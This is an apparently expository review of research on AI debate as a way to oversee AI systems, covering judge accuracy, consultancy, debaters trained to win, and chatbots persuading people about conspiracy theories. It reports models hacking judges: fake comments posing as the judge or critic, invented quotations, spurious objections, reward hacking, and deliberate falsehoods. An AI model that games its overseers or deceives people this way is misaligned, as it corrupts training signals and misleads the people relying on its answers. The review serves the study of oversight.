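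Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4 in place of the human debaters, and the advantage of debate disappeared. Judges were right 78% of the time with debate and 80% with consultancy. One reason was that GPT-4 was unconvincing when it defended wrong answers, which left an opponent little to add. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant defended the wrong answer and 74% when it defended the right one. When human consultants defended wrong answers, judges were right 60% of the time.

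### More persuasive AI debaters

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues found a clear gain from AI debaters. They had GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and select the most persuasive. The judge could not see the story and was told to trust only quotations that the software had matched to its text. Each debate lasted three rounds and at most 900 words.

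| Experiment | Debaters | Judges | Right with debate | Compared with | Right in comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | People | People with limited time to read the story | 72.2% | Excerpts without arguments | 74.8% |
| Michael and colleagues | People | People, story hidden | 84% | Consultancy | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People, story hidden | 78% | Consultancy | 80% |
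| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People, story hidden | 88% | Consultancy | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo, story hidden | 76% | Consultancy | 54% |

With only the question and the two answers, people were right 60% of the time and GPT-4 Turbo 48%.

Khan and colleagues then varied the debaters' skill by building 20 debaters from four language models with different amounts of selection and revision, and held a tournament among them. Each model won more often when it defended the right answer, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive debaters. Judges were more accurate with more persuasive debaters, but less accurate with more persuasive consultants.

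This is some of the best evidence for the refutation version, because the same improvement in persuasive skill had opposite effects depending on whether an opponent could reply. However, choosing the best of 16 drafts pushes a model toward successful lies far less than training it on thousands of verdicts would.

### What the hidden text contributes

Much of the judges' accuracy in these experiments came from the quotations. When Khan and colleagues showed AI judges only the debaters' quotations, the judges were more accurate than when they also read the arguments. They were least accurate when they read arguments without verified quotations. Without verification, a debater defending the wrong answer could invent a different story, and the judge could not detect it.

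A hidden text therefore suits debate unusually well. The judge knows almost nothing about the question, so nearly any real evidence helps. The honest debater has the whole story and often needs only to find the right passage. Single-step verifiability is then easy to satisfy, because the judge can settle the dispute by reading one quotation that the dishonest debater can't fake.

An opponent can also help without exposing a flaw in anyone's reasoning. Khan and colleagues found that additional rounds did not make AI judges more accurate, even though debaters answer each other in later rounds. Much of the gain from having an opponent may have come from judges seeing two selections of evidence instead of one.

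When nothing was hidden from the judge, the gain largely disappeared. Khan and colleagues ran debates on ten standard tests with GPT-4 as both debater and judge. On nine of them, debate was less accurate than a single model given the best of several ordinary prompts. Pairing GPT-4 debaters with a weaker judge, Claude 2, didn't help on a test of general knowledge either.

Kenton and colleagues examined this more systematically in 2024. They used nine sets of questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four language models judged. In three sets, the debaters could quote an article that the judge couldn't see. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, the judge saw everything the debaters saw.

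On the hidden articles, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, compared with answering alone. All of them did better still when they could read the article themselves. On the five text-only sets with nothing hidden, the results were mixed:

| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference |
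| Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same model as the debaters | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues read 24 of the debates in which Gemini 1.5 Pro, as judge, chose the wrong answer. Half were logic puzzles, and in 11 of those 12 the judge made a logical error. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw correctly, but the judge didn't use the point. The other 12 came from a test built around common misconceptions, and half of them involved an ambiguous question that the dishonest debater interpreted in its own favour.

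In the logic puzzles, then, the opponent often did its part of the refutation, but the judge failed to do its own. Judges have since improved. In 2026, Elasky and colleagues found gains from debate on programs and puzzles, which shows that debate can help even when nothing is hidden from the judge.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Michael and colleagues' debates were about obscure science fiction stories, on which hardly anyone has a prior opinion. In 91% of the debates, the judge began between 45% and 55% confident in either answer. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose a subject on which people do have opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. One claim, which someone who strongly supports masks could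 easily get wrong, was that homemade cloth masks block fewer bacteria and viruses than surgical masks.

One copy of GPT-4o argued that the claim was true and another argued that it was false, both using sources the experimenters had given them. The judges could question them over three rounds. In the comparison condition, a single GPT-4o consultant defended a randomly assigned side. Each judge gave an answer before and after the debate or consultation.

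Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged, at 61.4% before and 60.0% after. Mainstream judges and sceptics both gained about seven percentage points from debate. Consultancy lowered the mainstream judges' accuracy from 63.4% to about 56% but raised the sceptics' from 59.3% to 64.3%. Among the sceptics, the difference between debate and consultancy could be due to chance.

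Debate mainly protected judges from being talked out of a correct answer. Mainstream judges went from right to wrong in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies. There was less evidence that debate corrected firmly held mistakes. Of the judges who started out wrong and very confident, 33% changed their minds after a debate and 42% after a consultancy, though that difference could be due to chance. The belief bias that worried Irving and colleagues may therefore persist in debate even when average accuracy rises.

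Rahman and colleagues also used GPT-4o as the judge. It chose the correct answer in 69.8% of debates, about as often as the human judges did. When it played characters with those judges' backgrounds and opinions, and the debaters knew these details, its accuracy rose to 78.5%.

### A consultant who must be wrong half the time

The average for consultancy hides two very different situations. Separating the sessions by whether the consultant was defending the right answer gives these figures:

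| What the judge heard | Sessions | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| A consultant defending the right answer | 218 | 61.9% | 83.9% |
| A consultant defending the wrong answer | 230 | 60.9% | 37.4% |

A consultant with no opponent raised judges' accuracy by 22 points when it defended the truth and lowered it by about 23 when it defended a falsehood. Truth therefore had no advantage, contrary to the persuasion version of the premise. When both sides argued, judges moved seven points towards the truth, as the refutation version predicts.

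The table also shows why debate compares well with consultancy when consultants must defend the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right far more often with a truthful consultant than with a debate. If the consultant had been right on about 70% of questions, and judges had trusted it to the same extent, consultancy would have matched debate. If it had been right on 90%, judges would have been right 79% of the time.

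Zhang and colleagues point out that everyday use of AI, where a person decides whether to accept one model's answer, has the same structure as consultancy. But an assistant that is usually right is a stronger competitor to debate than a consultant that must be wrong half the time. When Kenton and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Pro for its own answers, it got 88% right on the hidden-article questions, 84% on the text-only questions with nothing hidden and 71% on the questions with images.

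Michael and colleagues chose the even split partly to make both answers equally likely before anyone spoke, as in their debates. They meant consultancy as a worst case, so the comparison tests whether an opponent protects a judge from an unreliable adviser. It doesn't show that debate would improve on the advice people get now.

Kenton and colleagues tried to correct for this by comparing debate with a consultant that defends the answer it would have given anyway. Judges believed this consultant about as often when it was wrong as when it was right. When it faced an opponent, judges rejected its wrong answers much more often and its right ones slightly more often. On the hidden articles, where the model was usually right, judges were more accurate overall with the consultant than with debate.

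If the verdicts are used for training, the kinds of errors judges make matter as well as their overall accuracy. Each time a judge accepts a wrong answer, training rewards the model for giving it. A method that catches more of these errors could be worth using even if it sometimes rejects a correct answer. The acceptable number of rejected correct answers depends on how common and how harmful the wrong ones are.

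### Defending a falsehood on request

For their comparison, Kenton and colleagues reused debates in which the debaters had been assigned sides rather than choosing them. They worked out afterwards which debater was defending the answer the model preferred.

A debater assigned to defend a wrong answer may be a poor substitute for one that decides to lie. Developers train most chatbots to be honest, and Khan and colleagues found that their debaters often conceded when given the wrong answer. They reduced the problem by using the wrong option that the reading test's checkers had named the best decoy, since a long story usually contains something that seems to support it. They also advised other experimenters not to tell a debater that its answer is wrong, since it may then give up. If it gave up every time, the judge would always be right, and nobody would learn whether an opponent can refute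 a determined liar.

Experimenters also choose the question and the false answer, whereas a real liar can wait for a good opportunity. Suppose judges catch 95% of lies on nine questions out of ten, but only 20% on the tenth. If debaters have to lie on every question, judges catch 87.5% of the lies. A debater that lies only on the tenth succeeds 80% of the time. Kenton and colleagues similarly found that judges did worse against wrong answers the consultant had picked itself than against wrong answers it was assigned, probably because the consultant makes its own mistakes on harder questions.

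A debater defending the right answer may still be dishonest. In at least one of Michael and colleagues' debates, such a debater decided that a deliberate lie would help. In 8% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had caught the debater defending the right answer saying something false.

Carro and colleagues tried to separate what a debater believes from what it has to defend. They put 300 contested questions to four models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, repeating and rewording each question. They kept the 145 questions that each model answered consistently and recorded those answers as the models' opinions. The models then debated each other, arguing both for and against their recorded opinions. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged the debates. It saw the same questions as the debaters, who had no text hidden from it. Its accuracy could not be measured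 because the questions had no agreed answers.

All four models were more persuasive when they defended their own opinions. Carro and colleagues interpret this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Yet when they had another model, GPT-5, compare individual arguments without telling it the debaters' opinions, it preferred the arguments that went against the debater's opinion. It rated these clearer and more relevant for all four models. They also tended to contain more evidence and attack the opponent more.

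Carro and colleagues suggest that lying may take more effort and so produce more elaborate arguments, as it sometimes does in people. A simpler explanation is the judge's own opinions. In debates where both sides spoke at once, its verdicts on each question were about 85% consistent, whichever models were arguing. If the judge tended to share the debaters' opinions, which is plausible for models trained in similar ways, those opinions would win even when the arguments for them were worse. The experiment would then measure agreement between models more than the difficulty of lying.

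When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won significantly more often than chance in five of the six pairings. Kenton and colleagues had found no significant difference between taking turns and speaking at once, but most of their questions had correct answers, which may have limited the advantage of speaking last. Kovařík and Carey's warning sign, a verdict that depends on who speaks last, may therefore be most useful on contested questions.

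### When debaters outgrow the judge

The early experiments give some reason to hope that debate will help judges more as AI improves. When Michael and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with skilled people, judges' accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debates and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancies. Kenton and colleagues also found that stronger debaters led to more accurate verdicts, though the effect was small and clearest when the judge relied on the debaters for quotations.

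But the debaters in these experiments were at most somewhat more capable than the judge, and often their only advantage was having read the text. Elasky and colleagues describe a study of wider gaps in ability by Engels and colleagues (2025), which compared four contests between an overseer and the system it oversees: debate, the party game Mafia, a search for backdoors hidden in code, and wargames. The study measured ability with Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player rated 400 points higher should win about ten games out of eleven.

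For a given gap in ratings, oversight succeeded most often in debate, but in all four contests it succeeded less often as the system being overseen became stronger. Engels and colleagues were interested in nested oversight, where each system supervises a somewhat stronger one. Small failure rates add up quickly in such a chain. If each of five steps independently succeeds 90% of the time, all five succeed only 59% of the time.

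Self-play can give a liar an equally strong opponent, but it doesn't strengthen the judge. An opponent may find every flaw and still lose if the judge can't follow the explanation, as happened in Kenton and colleagues' logic puzzles.

Honest debaters may also have succeeded so far partly because their opponents lied poorly. Michael and colleagues acknowledged that their debaters could have missed some dishonest strategies or given up on them too soon. Reading the transcripts can't rule this out, because a reader would have to invent the missing lie and guess whether the judge would have believed it. The researchers thought finding such strategies would require much stronger pressure to win, which may be practical only with AI debaters.

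## What happens when AI debaters are trained to win

Reinforcement learning pushes debaters much harder to win. It makes a debater more likely to repeat whatever persuaded the judge, whether that was a sound argument or a trick. Even if honesty is the best strategy, a model may never learn it, because its strategies keep changing or because it learns to exploit the judge's weaknesses first.

### Cycles and reward hacking

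In rock-paper-scissors, two players who keep switching to whatever beats the other's latest habit cycle without ever reaching the equilibrium. "AI Safety via Debate" (2018) describes the risk of a similar cycle, in which honest debaters forget how to expose lies and one of them starts lying again. It notes that training against a pool of older opponents sometimes prevents this. The first AlphaGo used such a pool, but later versions did not. Win rates may not reveal a cycle, because they can stay level while both debaters change.

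Training can also converge on reward hacking, where a model raises its score by exploiting the judge's errors rather than by doing the task better. Suppose a model solves 60% of problems, and the judge accepts 90% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones. The model's average score is 0.70. If it learns a phrase that makes the judge accept 80% of its wrong solutions, its score rises to 0.86. To reach that score without the phrase, it would have to solve 92% of the problems.

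Such a phrase may also work on every problem, while a mathematical technique helps with only a few. When Kenton and colleagues trained models on a fifth of their usual problems, the models' skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than their skill at mathematics.

### An early success with assigned sides

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to debate questions about stories that the judge couldn't see. Earlier attempts to train debaters had not made judges significantly more accurate. Each debater wrote two speeches for an assigned answer, and its reward was the judge's final confidence in that answer. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers had further trained on earlier verdicts. They did this mainly because the original model was overconfident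 and agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time.

The four-point gain in judge accuracy came only from debate training, not from consultancy training. To see how much of debate's advantage came from refutation, the researchers also showed the judge side-by-side speeches from two consultants who argued for opposite answers without reading each other's work. This closed most of the gap between debate and ordinary consultancy, so much of the benefit came from hearing a case for each answer.

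The experiment shows that training debaters to win does not necessarily make verdicts worse. It is weaker evidence about whether training makes a model honest, because the debaters did not choose which answer to defend.

### A generator and a critic

In a 2026 experiment, Kenton and colleagues let the model choose its own answer to problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students. Alice, the generator, writes a solution that ends in an answer, and Bob, the critic, writes a short critique of it. The judge then votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward is her share of the votes, and Bob gets the rest. If Alice wins six votes, she receives 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25.

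A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both debating roles and learned from both. The judge, a weaker model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed the same throughout. Working alone, the judge solved about 67% of the problems held back for testing. The debating model started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

For comparison, Kenton and colleagues trained the same model without Bob, rewarding Alice when the judge accepted her solution. They also trained it with the correct answers instead of a judge, as a rough upper limit. In the other runs, they used the correct answers only to measure progress.

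| Source of Alice's reward | Peak accuracy on held-back problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge, after reading Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues estimated a 99.87% probability that debate's peak was really higher. They acknowledged that this estimate is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

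The two-point gain is modest, but the results after the peak matter more. Without Bob, Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell, whereas with Bob her accuracy stayed near its peak. On the tasks that debate is meant for, developers won't have correct answers they can use to decide when to stop training, so a method whose accuracy stays near its peak is much safer to use.

The judge's performance followed the same pattern. Kenton and colleagues measured it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 if every verdict is right and around 0 if the verdicts are no better than guesses. The coefficient fell steadily during training without Bob but remained stable for much longer with him.

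### How the judge was fooled, and how a critic helped

Without a critic, Alice learned to write comments that seemed to come from the judge or from Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The judge never changed, so Alice's writing must have caused the drop.

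In one problem, a secretary always types the top letter on a pile. The boss adds letters 1 to 9 in order during the day, and by lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. In how many orders could the secretary type the remaining letters after lunch? Alice assumed that letter 9 always arrives after lunch and is typed first. Each of the other seven letters is either still on the pile or not, so her assumption gives 2⁷ = 128 orders.

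But letter 9 might already be finished, or might arrive after the secretary has typed some of the others. If k of the first seven letters remain, there are k + 2 possible orders instead of one, and the total is 704. In her solution, Alice claimed that "Bob can't find flaws", although there was no Bob in that run, and called the problem an "easy win". The judge accepted her answer of 128.

In the runs with a critic, Bob sometimes did what the refutation version of the premise requires. One problem concerned three positive numbers whose product is 1 and whose sum, added to the sum of their reciprocals, is 8. Alice had to find the smallest possible product of the two sums. She assumed the numbers' sum could be as low as about 3.62 and got an answer of about 15.86.

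Bob replied that no three such numbers have that sum, because the cubic equation they would have to satisfy has only one real solution. The judge checked this point and rejected the answer. The true minimum is about 15.97, so Alice was off by less than 1%. The judge could reject her answer without working out the right one because Bob had shown it what to check.

Kenton and colleagues also looked for cycles, in which new versions of a debater keep beating recent opponents without getting better overall. They paired versions of Alice with versions of Bob from slightly earlier and later in training. They found no clear cycle, but Alice stopped making consistent progress after about 40% of training and Bob after about 25%.

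This result is reassuring, but it is a limited test of the cycle feared in 2018, which begins when there are no lies left to catch. Even at the peak, about a quarter of Alice's answers were wrong, so Bob always had mistakes to practise on. The researchers had also cut the size of each training update by three quarters to keep the two-player game stable.

### A weaker judge and an extra round

Because the judge could solve two thirds of the problems without the debaters, Kenton and colleagues weakened it by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. They compared training with no critic, with a critic, and with a critic followed by a rebuttal from Alice.

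The weakened judge performed worst with no critic and best with a rebuttal. With that judge and a rebuttal, Alice was nearly as accurate as with the standard judge and a critic. The rebuttal did not help with the standard judge, which was already performing well. Extra rounds can therefore partly compensate for a weak judge.

The debaters did not become more honest, however. Before the weakened judge, Bob relied mainly on bluffs. He invented quotations from Alice's solution or falsely said that she had misread the problem, and he put his accusations in bold and capital letters. The judge was easily swayed. In the runs with a rebuttal, Alice replied in the same style, but her rebuttals still seemed to turn the judge's attention back to the mathematics.

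### Debaters told to mislead

In another set of runs, Kenton and colleagues told Alice to write a convincing solution with a wrong final answer. At first she complied, though not always skilfully. One solution included "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". As training went on, she stopped following the instruction and solved the problems. Her accuracy peaked at about the same level as in the ordinary runs, both with and without a critic.

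Solving the problem was evidently an easier way to win than hiding a mistake. This supports the training version of the premise, but a model can unlearn an instruction much more easily than a goal it acquired in earlier training. Kenton and colleagues call this a relatively mild test.

Bob's instructions also made little difference. In the main experiment, one version of his prompt told him to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, while another told him to present the strongest evidence against Alice. Bob often conceded early in training, but by the end he attacked nearly every solution under both prompts, for instance by asking whether a problem referred to real or complex numbers.

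This is because Bob is rewarded only when the judge votes against Alice. If Alice is right and Bob says so, he can expect few votes, while a quibble might win him one or two. In the 2018 game, by contrast, both debaters could defend the same answer.

When Kenton and colleagues told Bob to mislead the weakened judge, Bob invented arithmetic errors, and training did not correct this. The judge's verdicts got worse, but Alice's accuracy improved about as much as it did with an ordinary Bob.

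### Why the critic needed a word limit

All the successful runs limited Bob's critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. In preliminary runs without a limit, his critiques became much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour longer arguments. Kenton and colleagues write in a companion post that accuracy then collapsed. They think hacking the judge is probably the default result of debate training unless the rules restrain the players.

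Even without knowing the correct answers, developers would notice a critic who wins nearly every debate, but they might not notice one who wins slightly too often. The length limit can also leave the judge to find more of a flaw alone, because Bob can explain an impossible sum in 60 words but may need several hundred for a subtler mistake.

Bob also has the advantage of seeing Alice's whole solution before he chooses his attack, while she has to prepare for every attack he might make.

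A further experiment tested Bob's ability to find the flaw separately from his ability to get the judge to see it. Kenton and colleagues kept Alice fixed and trained only Bob, this time using the correct answers. He learned reasonably well when they rewarded him for saying whether her solution was right, but improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the right verdict.

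Bob could therefore recognise the truth more easily than he could defend it. The judge may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or too reluctant to change its mind. The rules also made judging harder, because the judge had to decide whether Alice's final answer was correct, and a flawed solution can still end in the right answer. Even after accepting that a step was wrong, the judge might have had to solve the problem itself.

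This is probably the most troubling result for the refutation version of the premise. It suggests that a critic trained to win, unlike the untrained critics that Elasky and colleagues tested, learns to exploit the judge's blind spots before it learns to explain the truth.

### When the critic wins and accuracy still rises

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with concurrent experiments by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a generator and a critic on mathematics problems. That generator also became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and the weaker judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In debates with four statements, the critic first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in the last statement, when the generator could no longer reply.

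A generator can learn from a judge that is getting worse, because training responds to differences in reward, not to its overall level. Suppose the critic gets the judge to reject 90% of right solutions and 98% of wrong ones. The judge is wrong about most right solutions, but a right solution still wins five times as often as a wrong one, so training still favours right solutions. If the critic could get the judge to reject 99% of both, the generator would have nothing to learn from. Something like this may have happened in Kenton and colleagues' runs without a word limit.

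The two teams also used different problems and models. Kenton and colleagues say that Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its easier problems and judge most solutions to them. They think this is why Wells and colleagues limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens (short pieces of text). Wells and colleagues also let the critic write much longer attacks than Kenton and colleagues did. When the judge was stronger, the critic took longer to learn to exploit it.

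The studies therefore agree more than their headline results suggest. In both, the generator's answers improved and the critic learned to manipulate the judge. Kenton and colleagues limited the manipulation by restricting what the critic could say.

### Does the critic need training?

In 2026, Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate, imitated training by choosing the best of many samples. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 questions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker judge scored every combination. Picking the highest-scoring of ten or twenty solutions imitates a generator trained to win, and picking the most damaging critique imitates a trained critic. With 20 rebuttals to each critique, one question took about 52,500 model calls and cost around $500.

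On programming problems, picking the solutions that the judge rated highest lowered accuracy. Adding a critic removed this effect, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further. The rebuttal also helped on visual puzzles but hurt on proofs in the proof-checking language Lean, where letting the generator think longer was more useful than debate.

Picking the most damaging critique hardly changed the results. A critic that had only been told to criticise already provided nearly all the benefit. If the same is true of training, developers could leave the critic untrained and avoid most of Bob's tricks.

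Preliminary runs by Kenton and colleagues suggest the opposite. Training with a fixed critic gave results similar to or worse than training without one, and they concluded that Bob had to learn alongside Alice. The results may differ because sampling only chooses among solutions the model would have written anyway, separately for each question, while training can carry a trick that works on one question over to thousands of others. A fixed critic's blind spot then becomes as easy to exploit as a fixed judge's.

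Arcadia Alignment acknowledges this limitation. It also notes that its questions may have been too easy for a stronger critic to make a difference, and that its method could have missed a small benefit.

### Evolving better persuaders

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, improved the debaters' prompts and left the models unchanged. They began with 35 prompts in seven styles, such as rationality, authority and emotional appeal. Debaters using these prompts competed in debates about stories the judge couldn't see. In each generation, the weaker half of the prompts in each style was dropped, and a language model wrote variations on the rest.

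One set of runs rewarded prompts for winning debates, and another rewarded pairs of prompts for helping the judge reach the correct answer. After 20 generations, the prompts selected for winning did at least as well on new questions as those selected for truth. Their drop in accuracy from familiar to new questions was also up to 13.94% smaller. Prompts that won more debates generally led judges to more accurate verdicts, with a correlation of 0.89 in one experiment.

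That experiment used only ten questions. The correlation also covers all seven styles, and including the one that Reedi and colleagues deliberately kept inept probably makes it look stronger.

The debaters' strategies are less reassuring. Rational strategies led for most of the run that Reedi and colleagues show in detail, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two generations. If the run had stopped at generation 17, rational strategies would have appeared to win. Accurate verdicts don't rule out deception, because the side with the right answer can also use deceptive methods.

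Better rules may not remove the problem. In *When Debate Fails* (2026), Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning to train language models on prover-estimator debate. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions but still reported misaligned incentives.

### Keeping Alice and discarding Bob

Kenton and colleagues don't need Bob to be honest, because they keep only Alice's first answer after training. They compare Bob to a defence lawyer who argues as forcefully as possible whether or not the client is guilty, and they accept that he may lie. In doing so, they give up part of the original hope that both debaters would tell the truth. Their results support the training version of the premise for Alice's answers to mathematics problems, but not for Bob's critiques.

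They also assume that the debaters compete. Two models that already shared a harmful aim could cooperate to fool the judge. Kenton and colleagues therefore want to start debate training with models that are not yet inclined to do this, and use the training to keep them that way.

But Alice and Bob are the same model. Kenton and colleagues want accurate rewards mainly because rewarding small acts of cheating could make a model more likely to cheat in general. For example, a coding agent that earns rewards by tampering with its tests might start to ignore its users' wishes elsewhere. The same could happen with Bob, because every vote he wins with an invented quotation also rewards the model that will later answer as Alice. Training two separate models would avoid this but take twice the memory. Kenton and colleagues leave to future work whether debate training makes a model less deceptive outside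 the debate.

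## What experiments with a single AI persuader test

People usually talk to one AI at a time, with no opponent to rebut it. Several large experiments have measured how far such an AI can move people towards true and false beliefs. Some found that chatbots spread falsehoods about as well as they correct them. How much this weakens the case for debate depends on which version of the premise the experiments tested.

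### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Costello and colleagues ran four studies with 3,996 American adults. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept only people whose rating fell between 25 and 75, and randomly assigned each of them to a chatbot that argued either for or against the theory. The conversation usually took five to ten minutes, and afterwards the participant rated the theory again.

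An automated fact-checker rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so arguing for a theory nearly always meant arguing for a falsehood. In the first study, both chatbots were allowed to invent evidence. Researchers had removed the safeguards from the version of GPT-4o they ran on, so it almost never refused a request.

Belief started at about 55. It rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when the chatbot argued against it. The difference of 1.5 points could easily be due to chance, so on average the truth had no advantage.

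Very large changes in belief were more common toward the truth. Belief moved by at least 40 points in 16% of people who heard the case against a theory and 7% of those who heard the case for it. Costello and colleagues think the case for a theory convinced many people that the theory might have some merit, while the case against it led a smaller number to abandon it more fully.

A judge in a debate has to pick a winner, so these shifts change the verdict only when they cross 50. A move from 45 to 55 changes the outcome, while a larger move from 60 to 90 does not.

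The fact-checker also rated the chatbots' individual claims, and judged 26.5% of those supporting a theory to be false, compared with 11.8% of those against one. Yet participants rated the arguments for the theories higher, at an average of 4.1 out of 5 compared with 3.8, and said they had learned more from them. Their trust in AI also rose more when the chatbot argued for a theory. This may be partly because they had chosen theories they found somewhat believable, so a chatbot that argued for the theory was confirming their judgement.

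The second study used the ordinary GPT-4o with its safeguards in place. The model still tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, and belief rose by 11.9 points. When it took the honest side and argued against a theory, belief fell by about as much, 12.9 points, even though only 4.5% of its claims were false, compared with 22.8% when it argued for one.

### An instruction to stay truthful

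In the third study, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of false claims fell to 5.9% when it argued for a theory and 4.0% when it argued against one. Arguing for a theory now raised belief by only 4.6 points, while arguing against one still lowered it by 11.0 points.

Part of the change came from the chatbot abandoning its task. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't try, and it often argued against the theory instead. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When it did try to promote the theory, its effect was 64% as large as in the second study.

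A speaker can also mislead people with true statements, for example by mentioning a suspicious fact and leaving out the ordinary explanation. Belief still rose by 5.1 points in the quarter of the third study's pro-conspiracy conversations where the claims were most accurate. The same quarter in the first study showed a rise of 10.7 points, so even the chatbot that was free to lie could persuade people without telling many lies.

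This is a problem for any debate rule that requires the opponent to point to a false statement. A conversation in the third study contained about 12 checkable claims. If false claims were spread randomly across the pro-conspiracy conversations, about half of those conversations would contain none. Barnes and Christiano's rule about disputing which answer the claims support was meant for cases like this.

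### Newer models

For the fourth study, Costello and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of four newer models, again with permission to invent evidence. Three of them usually did as they were told:

| Model | Change in belief, arguing for | Change in belief, arguing against | False claims, arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
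| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

Neither direction was consistently more persuasive. Claude made the fewest false claims of the three models and raised belief the most, so making more false claims didn't seem to help. However, three models are too few to establish a pattern.

The fourth model, GPT-5.2, mostly did not follow the instruction to promote conspiracy theories. It argued against the theory in 62.5% of these conversations and refused in 15.6%, and belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points. Truth had a large advantage with GPT-5.2, but the advantage came from how OpenAI had trained the model, not from the listeners' ability to recognise a lie. Debate is meant for situations where supervisors can't assume the speaker is honest.

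The fourth study also asked participants to write a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they were to share it. Across the four models, arguing against a theory lowered the proportion of people willing to post in its favour by 23.9 percentage points. Arguing for a theory raised that proportion by only 8.8 points with Claude and 8.5 with Grok, and neither increase was clearly distinguishable from chance.

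Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they say in public, because sharing a falsehood can damage their reputation. If so, judges who have to defend their verdicts to others might be harder to mislead than judges who only record them on a slider. This would be easy to test in debates.

### What the quiz takers already knew

An earlier experiment seems to show that the truth has a large advantage even when the persuader has no opponent. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) gave people a quiz of ten questions with two possible answers each. One question was whether Socrates' most famous student was Plato or Zenon. Some people took the quiz alone, and others chatted about each question with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another person. For each question, the persuader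 was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when a quiz taker gave the answer they had argued for.

Quiz takers gave the answer Claude argued for in 88.6% of its truthful attempts and 45.7% of its deceptive ones, a gap of 43 percentage points. People who took the quiz alone answered 70.2% of questions correctly, so a persuader whom everyone ignored would appear to succeed about 70% of the time when arguing for right answers and 30% when arguing for wrong ones. Because that gap is already 40 points, most of the apparent advantage of truth reflects what people already knew.

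(This comparison is approximate because some questions asked about the future, such as whether a share price would rise. Claude didn't know the answers to those questions, so it treated its own best guess as correct.)

A better measure is how much the persuader changed people's accuracy. Claude's truthful arguments raised it by 12.2 points, to 82.4%, and its deceptive arguments lowered it by 15.1 points, to 55.1%. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, people were already right on 70% of the questions, which left more room for accuracy to fall than to rise. The larger drop therefore doesn't necessarily mean that lies were more persuasive.

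Comparing odds partly corrects for this, because evidence of a given strength multiplies the odds by the same factor whatever the starting odds. Without a persuader, the odds of a right answer were about 2.4 to 1. Claude's truthful arguments doubled those odds, and its deceptive arguments almost halved them. The table shows the same calculation for the human persuaders and for a follow-up study, which used another model, DeepSeek v3, and a partly different set of questions.

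| Persuader | Right alone | Right after truthful persuasion | Right after deceptive persuasion | Truth multiplies the odds by | Deception divides the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% | 55.1% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| People | 70.2% | 78.0% | 62.4% | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% | 57.8% | 1.7 | 2.2 |

On this measure, Claude and human persuaders were about as persuasive when arguing for the truth as for a falsehood, while DeepSeek was somewhat more persuasive when arguing for a falsehood.

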